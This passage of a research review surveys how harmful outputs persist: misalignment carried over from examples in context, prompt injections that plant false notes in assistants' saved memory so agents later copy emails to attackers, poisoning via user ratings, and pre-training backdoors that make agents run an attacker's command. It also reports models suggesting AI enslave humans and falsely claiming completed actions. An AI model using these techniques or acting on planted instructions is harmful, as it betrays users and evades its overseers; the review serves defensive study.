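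The harmful content was still necessary. When Liu and colleagues replaced the bad advice with sound advice of almost the same length and asked the model to continue in that style, it gave no misaligned answers. The same request with the harmful documents produced misaligned answers to 54.3% of the strictly unrelated questions in both subjects.

These last results are less surprising than the main one, because a model that copies a reckless attitude on request may simply be following instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. A description of a misaligned character, with no examples, worked too, producing misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in finance and 42.2% in sports. The question-and-answer prompts are better evidence of a habit spreading without being requested. Liu and colleagues tested four further layouts of this kind, none of which asked the model to imitate anything, on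 35 new questions. The examples produced 51 to 68 points more misalignment than the documents. (The rates were higher than in the main experiment partly because these questions came from tests designed to bring out bad traits.)

### The assistant's turns and a tool's output

Those experiments put the harmful answers in a prompt, whereas a jailbroken answer is part of the chat history, in a turn marked as the assistant's own. Liu and colleagues tested this by building real multi-turn conversations. Half of them had the harmful answers in earlier assistant turns, and the other half had them in the output of a tool, an external program that the model can call. In some conversations, the last user message also asked the model to continue the previous pattern, style and attitude.

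The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers among the 105 responses in each condition. The questions are the same 35 new ones used in the test of layouts.

| Model and subject | Assistant turns, no request | Assistant turns, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
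| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

To measure whether the request had more effect when the harmful text was in the assistant's turns, Liu and colleagues calculated

$$\Gamma = \big(\mathrm{EM}_{\text{assistant, request}} - \mathrm{EM}_{\text{assistant, none}}\big) - \big(\mathrm{EM}_{\text{tool, request}} - \mathrm{EM}_{\text{tool, none}}\big)$$

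For Gemini, Γ was 2.9 points in finance and 0.0 in sports, so the source of the text made little difference. For Grok, Γ was 34.3 points in finance and 17.1 in sports. Grok continued a pattern when it appeared in what looked like its own turns, but usually refused when the pattern came from a tool. The experiment used only three sets of harmful answers, and the result for Grok was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

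The low rates when the user did not ask the model to continue are more relevant to ordinary conversation. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers 53–68% of the time when the prompt contained an invented dialogue, but at most 4.8% of the time when the harmful answers were in real assistant turns and the user made no such request. Perhaps the model treats a dialogue that breaks off before an answer as text to complete, and a new chat message as a fresh question. But the wording of the last message also differed between the experiments, so this comparison cannot establish the reason.

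The automatic judge missed many failures in these later experiments. One person, again without knowing the conditions, checked 80 responses, including some chosen because they were borderline. The person agreed with the judge on all 14 responses it had flagged as misaligned and found 20 more. Of the 11 sampled responses from Gemini with a request to continue, the judge had flagged 2, while the person counted all 11 as misaligned. All the missed cases came from prompts that asked the model to follow the harmful pattern, so the true effect of such requests is probably larger than the table shows. The low rates without a request seem accurate.

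### Instructions to treat the text as evidence

A system message, which carries a developer's standing instructions, stopped the effect in Gemini. Liu and colleagues gave the model harmful answers and asked it to continue in their style, sometimes backing the request with a false claim of authority. They then repeated the same user messages with a system message that described the harmful answers as untrusted evidence. The rate of misaligned answers, which had ranged from 40.0% to 56.2%, fell to zero in 105 attempts for each of the four combinations of subject and attack.

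Like the warning against many-shot jailbreaking, this shows that a suitable instruction can outweigh a lot of harmful text. The model could still use the text, since it correctly extracted a code from the untrusted block in all 64 tests of each protected condition. But Liu and colleagues used fixed attacks and did not search for one that would bypass the system message.

They also tested text that a search system retrieved from a collection of harmful and sound documents. When the prompt presented the documents neutrally, 1.0% of answers to finance questions and 2.6% of answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt told the model to follow the behaviour in the same documents, the figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect was much weaker on the full set of finance test questions, where 7 of 256 answers were misaligned. Retrieved text can therefore affect advice on its own subject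 with little effect on anything else.

### Models that resisted the examples

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in the tests with finance advice and false beliefs. Each condition had only 32 responses, so the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The tests rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the study's judge, so its own result warrants a little extra caution.

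Grok 4.1 showed smaller effects than Gemini. It gave 10.9% misaligned answers after finance examples, 12.5% after examples of false beliefs, and none after documents. In Kimi K2.5, false beliefs had a weak effect and finance had almost none. Several older open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between examples and documents, even with up to 128 examples. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

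With two to eight finance examples, about 40% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned. The share fell to 7.8% with 64 examples because the model refused more often, whereas the many-shot results might suggest an increase. Liu and colleagues ran this test with a single series of examples, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the decline. Still, a defence that detects only very long lists of harmful examples would miss the shorter lists that affected Gemini most.

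### After a real jailbreak

In the condition closest to a jailbroken conversation, where the history contained eight harmful assistant answers and no request to continue, the models gave few or no misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A user who jailbreaks one of these models and then asks for help with a harmless problem will therefore probably get a normal answer, unless something else in the conversation prompts the model to keep behaving badly.

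The jailbreak prompt itself may do that. A role-play jailbreak, for example, can include an instruction to stay in character for the rest of the conversation. Since a description of a bad character was enough to affect Gemini's answers, that instruction could have more influence than the harmful answer that followed it. Removing the instruction while keeping the answer, and then doing the reverse, would show which matters.

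Liu and colleagues took the harmful answers in the conversation history from existing datasets, so the models hadn't written them. A model might continue its own text more readily than someone else's, because the style is its own and the prompt that produced the text is still in the context. But it might also recover more easily, since a real conversation often contains one harmful answer rather than eight.

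The inserted answers also differ from most jailbroken ones. They give reckless advice to people who asked for ordinary help, so continuing the pattern means giving bad advice to the next person as well. In a typical jailbreak, the user asks for something dangerous and the model provides it. Continuing that pattern means doing what the user asks, which is the right response to a harmless question. A model may therefore show considerable carry-over on the benchmark of later harmful requests while still answering harmless questions normally. To test this, researchers would have to jailbreak a susceptible model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and ask it both harmful and harmless questions in the same conversation, with fresh conversations for comparison.

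## Saved memory and later sessions

Starting a new chat clears the earlier conversation, but an assistant with saved memory can bring part of it back. In five studies from 2026, text planted in one session changed what assistants did in later sessions, in some conditions more than half the time. The planted text contained false facts and instructions, but none of the studies tested whether a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests still answers them in its next session.

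### From one session to the next

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe saved memory with two equations. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the notes an assistant already holds and U the user's message, including any attached document. While handling the message, the system may write new notes W, and the memory becomes

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M})$$

In a later session the user sends a new message U′. The system retrieves some of the notes, R(U′, $\mathcal{M}'$), adds them to the context and generates an answer:

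$$y = G\big(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big)$$

The weights are the same in both sessions. The answer changes because the model reads a note that it would not otherwise have seen.

Products differ in how they write and retrieve notes. In ChatGPT, the assistant writes them by calling a memory tool. Other systems use a memory manager, a second model that reads the exchange and decides what to keep. To retrieve notes, some systems put all of them into the context, some search for those closest in meaning to the new message, and some have another model choose which to include.

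An outsider can plant a note in the assistant's saved memory without access to the user's account. They put text in a web page, an email or a shared file, and when the user asks the assistant to read it, the text gets the assistant to save a note as if the user had wanted one. A saved rule for a certain kind of task can easily be mistaken for a backdoor in the weights.

### Saving, retrieving and acting on a false memory

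Pulipaka and colleagues tested six recent models with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of these memories, 500 concerned conversation, such as an invented preference for a brand, and 200 concerned an agent's actions with tools. They used an automated search to find reusable text meant to make the models save the memories. A judge model then checked whether the saved note meant what the attacker intended.

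The researchers tested later sessions separately, with 400 of the memories. Half of the later tasks were on a subject related to the planted memory. The table gives results in per cent on these related tasks for agents in which the assistant wrote its own notes and a separate model chose which to retrieve. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
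|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 56.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 67.3 |

The attack needs all three stages to succeed, so its overall rate is

$$P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

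Multiplying the rates for GPT-5.4 gives 0.970 × 0.98 × 0.83, or about 79%. This estimate is rough and probably too high, since Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for agents on related tasks. The product is exact only if the later rates were measured on the same memories the model saved. But the researchers supplied memories for the later tests whether or not the model being tested had saved them, because Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few to test.

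Sonnet's overall rate is low almost entirely because it rarely saved the false memory in the first stage. Once the note was in its context, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time. It saved memories about conversation more often, at 64.2%, while the two GPT models saved more than 99% of them.

The false memory's influence depended strongly on the subject of the later task. On unrelated agent tasks, the system retrieved the memory 13–18% of the time, and the models acted on it in 6–17% of those cases. The combined rate was at most 5% on these tasks and at most 1% in unrelated conversations. The 1% figure also suggests that the judge gave few false positives.

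With a memory manager, the models saved fewer false memories. GPT-5.4 with agent actions, for example, saved 61.5% instead of 97.0%. The manager received only the user's message and the assistant's reply, so the planted text had to affect the reply before it could reach the memory. In a smaller test with five managers, the average share of false memories saved across the six assistants ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%, depending on the manager.

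The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand in the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. This confirms that the method works on real products, but because the attacks were chosen for their earlier success, it doesn't show how often the method would work in general.

### Saved instructions that models do not follow

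A model can save an instruction and never follow it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured saving and following separately in 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each run had four sessions and used a simulated email system. In the first session, the agent searched a document collection for company rules and saved what it found, including a fake rule about copying outgoing emails to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to draft a status email.

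Eighteen of the 29 models sent an email to the attacker's address at least once, and seven did so in at least nine runs out of ten. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so in 40 runs each, although their memories contained the address in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively. These three models appeared to store the bad instruction but decline to act on it.

The simpler explanation was that the user had asked only for a draft. In 120 runs, only one of these agents had sent any email. Leong then changed the last task to supply the content and ask the agent to send the message. In 20 runs each, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker all 20 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Haiku 4.5 6 times.

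For the last two models, the wording of the saved note predicted whether they copied in the attacker. They did so in 11 of the 17 runs with a plain instruction in memory, and in none of the other 23, where the note was a warning, included a request for verification or did not mention the address. Leong points out that this association may not be causal, because a model that writes a cautious note may be more cautious anyway. Some other models saved a note without the attacker's address, or mentioned the address only in a security warning. A test that counts every saved note as a successful attack would misclassify these cases.

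In an earlier version of the study, a software error made the memory tool discard the rule and keep only its label. When Leong put the error back as a control, GPT-5.1 copied in the attacker in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the error. This is good evidence that the note's content caused the behaviour, at least in that model.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, found a similar gap between saving an instruction and acting on it in two agents that people run on their own computers, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. They hid a rule in the material for a quiz question and later asked the agent to do an office task that the rule covered, such as creating a calendar event. OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of trials and followed it in 55.5% of the later sessions. Claude Code saved it less often (66.9%) but followed it more often (81.7%).

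Since Claude Code's second rate is higher than its first, the later trials must have started from memories that already contained the rule. Multiplying the two rates for each model, then averaging across models, gives an overall rate of about 42% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results may not apply to Claude Code with Anthropic's models.

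### How long the effects last

Routine truncation of an agent's memory removes planted text only if nothing puts the text back. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash. One kind of memory they tested kept only the most recent text and cut off the oldest. Ordinary planted text disappeared once enough new text had arrived, but text designed to make the agent reload it every round remained for more than 20 rounds.

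Summarising the agents' history before storing it helped more. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agents stored their raw history, about 12% when they stored written reflections on their experience, and 3–15% with another form of summary. The summaries often left out the planted text but sometimes turned it into a general rule. In the tests of searchable memory, the agents had already gone through 300 rounds of exposure, so the results describe a heavily contaminated memory rather than the effect of reading one malicious page.

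Huang and colleagues gave agents up to five harmless tasks between the planting and the test. After five tasks, the success rate was lower than at the start in all eight combinations of agent and task, and the average had fallen from 80% to 67%, although they conclude that there was no consistent decline. OpenClaw's rate on email tasks fell from 36.7% to 10.0%, while Claude Code's rate on calendar tasks fell by one trial out of 30.

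The longest test comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. For each system, they refined one piece of text, planted it in the first session and followed it through a series of up to 60 sessions. The table gives percentages for series in which all tasks were of one type, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Saved | Later tasks with retrieval | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
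|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Nearly all the systems saved the planted text, and most of the differences between them arose after that. Graphiti, for example, stores full records of each session but retrieves short facts about how things are related. In one case the researchers inspected, the record contained the planted text word for word, but the retrieved facts did not include it.

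In longer series that mixed several types of task, the share of affected tasks declined over time in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, where the share was still about 15% after more than 30 sessions. Letta keeps some notes permanently in the context, so the planted text didn't have to be retrieved by a search each time.

Yet Letta also benefited most from a long harmless history. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the planted text affected none of Letta's later tasks and between 1.5% and 5.3% of those in the other systems. The older notes probably compete with the planted one for retrieval, and in Letta they may also influence which notes become permanent. A low rate per task can still add up over a long series. In Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45% of the series.

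Deleting only the original bad note may not be enough, because the agent may have saved the planted text in other notes. In the *MemoryDojo* experiments, agents often wrote new notes containing the text or added it to existing ones. With the refined text, this happened in 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved any of it.

Models can also pick up the rule again from the source document. When Leong removed the tool for reading saved notes, eight of nine open models no longer followed the planted rule. But in a further test, some models went back to the document collection, found the fake rule again and followed it. Mistral Large 3 did so in 39 of 40 runs. Many agents in the main experiment also reread the documents during the harmless sessions in between, so the saved notes may not account for all of the persistence there.

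### Defences before and after saving

The simplest defence is an instruction not to save memories solely because of text in outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain version and one they had refined by automated search, then let the attacker adapt to the refined version. The table gives the percentage of false memories about conversation that each model saved.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Refined instruction, adapted attack |
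|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

The plain instruction was enough for Gemini but nearly useless for the GPT models. The refined instruction seemed very effective until the attacker adapted to it, and then it largely failed on Kimi. With either instruction, the assistants still saved notes when users asked them to.

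Another option is to check documents before the agent reads them. In Leong's tests, three large commercial models each flagged the fake compliance rule in all 50 of their trials and raised no false alarms on ordinary compliance documents. Two small local models missed it every time. All the trials used the same malicious document, so the result doesn't show how well the large models would catch others.

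Prompt-level defences are less dependable once the note is in memory. Huang and colleagues put a safety reminder before and after the user's request. When the agent read outside material, they reminded it not to save rules without the user's confirmation. In the later session, they reminded it to ask before disclosing information because of a saved rule.

On the calendar task, the first reminder cut the rate at which Claude Code saved rules from PDFs from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for plain text the rate fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. The second reminder had almost no effect. Claude Code still followed the saved rule in 96.7% of sessions, the same as before, and OpenClaw's rate went from 97.8% to 96.7%. The calendar task had the highest later success rates of the four tasks for both agents, so the reminder might work better on the others.

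Three prompt defences in the *Zombie Agents* study also left the attack working more than 60% of the time. The paper suggests, plausibly, that this is because the defences tell the model to distrust outside material, but a saved note no longer looks like outside material once it comes from the agent's own memory. Unless the system records where each note originated, the model can't tell it from something the user said.

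Instructions can still work at this stage in some models. Leong told two OpenAI models not to act on forwarding rules from memory. GPT-5.1 obeyed in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1 mini ignored the instruction in all 50. Labelling the retrieved note as unvalidated had no effect on either model. The successful instruction named exactly the kind of rule the attacker had planted, which a developer could not always do in advance.

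Changing the retrieved note is more direct. In three open models, a filter that removed unfamiliar email addresses and forwarding instructions from notes cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. The filter used simple pattern matching, and Leong warns that an attacker could evade it by disguising the address.

### Planted notes and lost refusals

A planted note mostly works by misrepresenting what the user wants. Inviting someone to a meeting or copying them on an email is normal for an assistant, and harmful here only because the user never asked for it. Unlike a jailbreak, such a note usually doesn't have to overcome refusal training, so the success rates in this section are not evidence that refusal has weakened.

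Some of the instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues planted are harder to classify because they involved taking over computer systems or leaking private data. A model might refuse some of these if a user asked directly. But the researchers measured whether the agent's behaviour reflected the planted memory, not whether it refused less often than in a session without the note.

None of the five studies measured refusals of harmful requests in a later session, so they leave open whether a jailbreak's effect can persist through saved memory. This would require the same three stages: the assistant would have to save something from the jailbroken conversation, the product would have to retrieve it, and the note would have to make the model less likely to refuse. The first two stages are clearly possible for other kinds of text. The third is uncertain because a short note may leave out whatever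 made the jailbreak work. As within a single conversation, an instruction to stay in character seems more likely to have an effect than a record of one harmful answer.

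## Harmful outputs as training data for later models

Training on harmful text can have lasting effects on a model, but a jailbroken answer affects a later model only if a provider or website keeps it, a developer selects it for training, and its effect survives any safety training that follows. Researchers have tested some of these steps together, but none of the experiments below follows a real jailbroken answer through all of them.

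### One user's ratings

Many chat products let users rate answers, and some providers train on the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single user could exploit this to change the model for everyone. Their attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes the answers. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a sound answer and a bad one, and gives a thumbs up when it picks the bad one.

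In separate tests, GPT-5 produced the bad answer 43% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 47% of the time. Prompting a model for such an answer is milder than a jailbreak because the model has little reason to refuse.

The main experiments used Zephyr 7B and a training method called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which needs only one rating per answer. For a prompt x, an answer y and a rating f of +1 or −1, the loss is

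$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here P_ref is the model before this training, z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from it overall, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes an answer more probable after a thumbs up and less probable after a thumbs down. Because x includes the attacker's odd instructions, the experiment tests whether the change also affects answers to people who ask the plain question.

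On multiple-choice questions, 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 raised the model's preference for a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the rated prompts also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. General ability hardly changed.

Each question had only two options, so a rate of 51% means that the model chose the true and false claims about equally often. That is still a large change from 5%, but training on prompts that ask for a random choice might itself make the model choose more randomly. Repeating the training with random ratings would show how much the attacker's ratings contributed.

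When the questions were open-ended, the invented facts and false news mostly disappeared. The model returned to its earlier answers in every configuration with up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code, however, did carry over to open-ended coding tasks. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

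The attack's effect also depended on the training method. Hillel and colleagues repeated it with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The reported rates were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though they call the effects comparable.

### What the experiment assumes about the provider

Hillel and colleagues built the training data with a program that combined attack prompts with prepared answers and ratings, rather than collecting ratings from a live product. They mixed in a public dataset to represent ordinary users. The simulated provider trains on the whole exchange, including the strange prompt, without filtering. A real provider might discard such prompts or limit how many ratings it takes from one account.

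The attacker also supplied a large share of the data. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and they have some evidence for this. When 100 poisoned examples were diluted with 10,000 clean ones, a share of about 1%, they still produced a 73% success rate on false news. Any claim that a few hundred ratings would have an effect among millions is an extrapolation.

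The poisoned training was the last stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether later safety training would undo the effect. None of the targets involved refusals. Rando and Tramèr's malicious annotators did target refusals, but they could label the training data directly, which an ordinary user can't.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A successor trained on harmful answers might also become misaligned on unrelated topics. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested, for example, that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about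 50%.

The results from the control models are more relevant to jailbreaks. Models trained on secure code did not show similar misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues infer that both the content of the training examples and the assistant's apparent intent in them matter.

They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. The latter complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but misbehaved elsewhere.

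In a typical jailbroken conversation, a user asks for something harmful and gets it. Such conversations resemble the data used to train the models that stopped refusing, so training on many of them would probably weaken refusal without producing a model that gives bad advice to everyone. Conversations in which the model secretly harmed an ordinary user would be a bigger concern.

Diluting harmful training data with harmless data seems to protect against broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. In the same study, a short round of training on harmless examples, even from a different subject, notably reduced it. The false claims in Hillel and colleagues' study survived much heavier dilution, but they were single claims repeated many times and tested mostly with multiple-choice questions.

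### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and removed refusals

How a developer uses harmful answers also affects the resulting model. A developer can train a model to imitate them (fine-tuning) or reward it for producing similar ones (reinforcement learning). *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares these two methods with removing the refusal direction from the weights, an edit introduced by Arditi and colleagues. The study applied all three to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs used 64 harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers and another model scored them, giving higher scores to worse violations.

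All three methods raised harmful compliance nearly to the top of a five-point scale, but the models' other abilities differed greatly. The table shows percentage accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The last column shows how often the model accepted a question about something that does not exist, so lower is better.

| Model | Version | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions | False acceptance |
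|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen | Harmful fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 96.8 |
| Qwen | Harmful reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen | Refusal direction removed | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama | Original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama | Harmful fine-tuning | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 98.3 |
| Llama | Harmful reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 97.0 |
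| Llama | Refusal direction removed | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 12.5 |

Fine-tuning did the most damage and almost eliminated Llama's ability in mathematics and coding. Fine-tuning doesn't always do this, since Nikolić and colleagues used it to remove their artificial refusals with little loss. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they had to train longer to match the compliance of the other models, did not fully match the training settings, and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Reinforcement learning kept these three abilities almost intact in both models, although Llama's score on a truthfulness test fell from 55.0% to 45.0%.

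The models trained by reinforcement learning could also still identify harmful requests. When asked to judge such a request instead of answering it, they classified it as a policy violation that an assistant should refuse, much as the original models did. The fine-tuned models had largely lost this ability. Removing the refusal direction weakened it in Qwen but hardly changed it in Llama.

Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, this lowered the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and to 2.7 in Llama. Among the fine-tuned models, it lowered the score only from 4.8 to 4.1 in Qwen but from 4.9 to 2.5 in Llama, slightly more than in the Llama trained with reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that the fine-tuned models barely responded to the instruction is therefore true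 only of Qwen. Perhaps the fine-tuned Llama, which was badly damaged, wrote less usable answers when the prompt became more complicated.

Restoring the original refusal direction in the activations repaired the models that had lost only that direction. It partly repaired the models trained by reinforcement learning and had no effect on the fine-tuned ones. This suggests that damage from imitating harmful answers may be harder to reverse with a simple edit, but the result is only weak evidence of how well ordinary safety training would work.

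As another side effect of reinforcement learning, the models claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing, presumably because the training had rewarded compliance of any kind. Fifty further steps that rewarded admitting a limitation cut the rate of these false acceptances from 97.0% to 2.0% for Llama and from 98.8% to 78.8% for Qwen. Both models remained about as willing to answer harmful requests as before.

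Reinforcement learning on just eight examples from a single harmful category, such as deception or violence, weakened refusal broadly, with an average harmfulness score of about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories. But these training sets contained only harmful requests, whereas a developer who accidentally kept some jailbroken conversations would mix them with far more ordinary ones.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

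A model's outputs can carry its traits without mentioning them, so filtering out harmful answers may not keep those traits out of a training set. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student often named the same animal as its favourite, though it had never seen the teacher's instruction. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect can also transmit misaligned behaviour and is particularly strong when teacher and student share a base model, as they do in the usual setup described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

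Betley and colleagues also trained a student model on 14,927 number sequences from a model told to be evil. The student gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like its training data. But the sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so they were not meaningless.

Subliminal learning requires the model that generates the training data and the model trained on it to share a base model, which limits how it could affect successors. A new version built on the same base model meets this condition, but a model pre-trained from scratch may not. A competitor's model trained on text copied from the web may not meet it either.

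Subliminal learning may also be less robust than the first results suggested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined open models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common type of adapter that adds a small correction to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are thin matrices, α is a constant, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. The trait passed from teacher to student only within a range of ranks, and that range differed between animals. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all the weights.

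The effect also depended on the context. In one case, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, and in 0.9% when the test used a different one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. This dependence on specific text resembles an unintended backdoor.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not say how that service updates the weights, so the objection about LoRA applies most clearly to the open models. These results give some reason to expect less subliminal transfer when a developer trains a successor by updating all its weights, but Nief and colleagues tested mainly small models and harmless preferences.

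Phantom transfer, a related effect, makes filtering look harder. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, report that a bias can pass through a dataset even after every explicit reference to it is removed, and that none of the filters or detectors tested on such data works reliably. Their method compares a dataset's answers with clean answers to find the topic they lean towards. It identified the topic with a correlation of 0.83 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) when they knew which teacher had written the data, but only 0.46 when they did not.

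### Poison that has to survive safety training

Harmful text in a pre-training set is the hardest to give a lasting effect, because developers fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning and preference training.

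Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. Poisoned models produced gibberish when given a trigger, revealed their prompts, or favored a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The fourth attack, the one most like a jailbreak, failed. Its poisoned documents were chats in which a user makes a harmful request with a trigger and the assistant complies. After safety training, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger. The trigger did often make them incoherent, so the poisoning still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests properly, and that a more capable model might have kept the behaviour.

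A newer experiment makes it harder to rely on safety training as a filter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They again poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and kept all later training clean. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

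| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in requests | Rare trigger inserted by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the natural trigger, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent. These controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour.

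Allowing 32 tries makes the rates higher than a user would see on a single try. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure, and 0.35% would produce the 10.5% figure. These lower rates may still be enough for an attacker who needs only one success over many uses.

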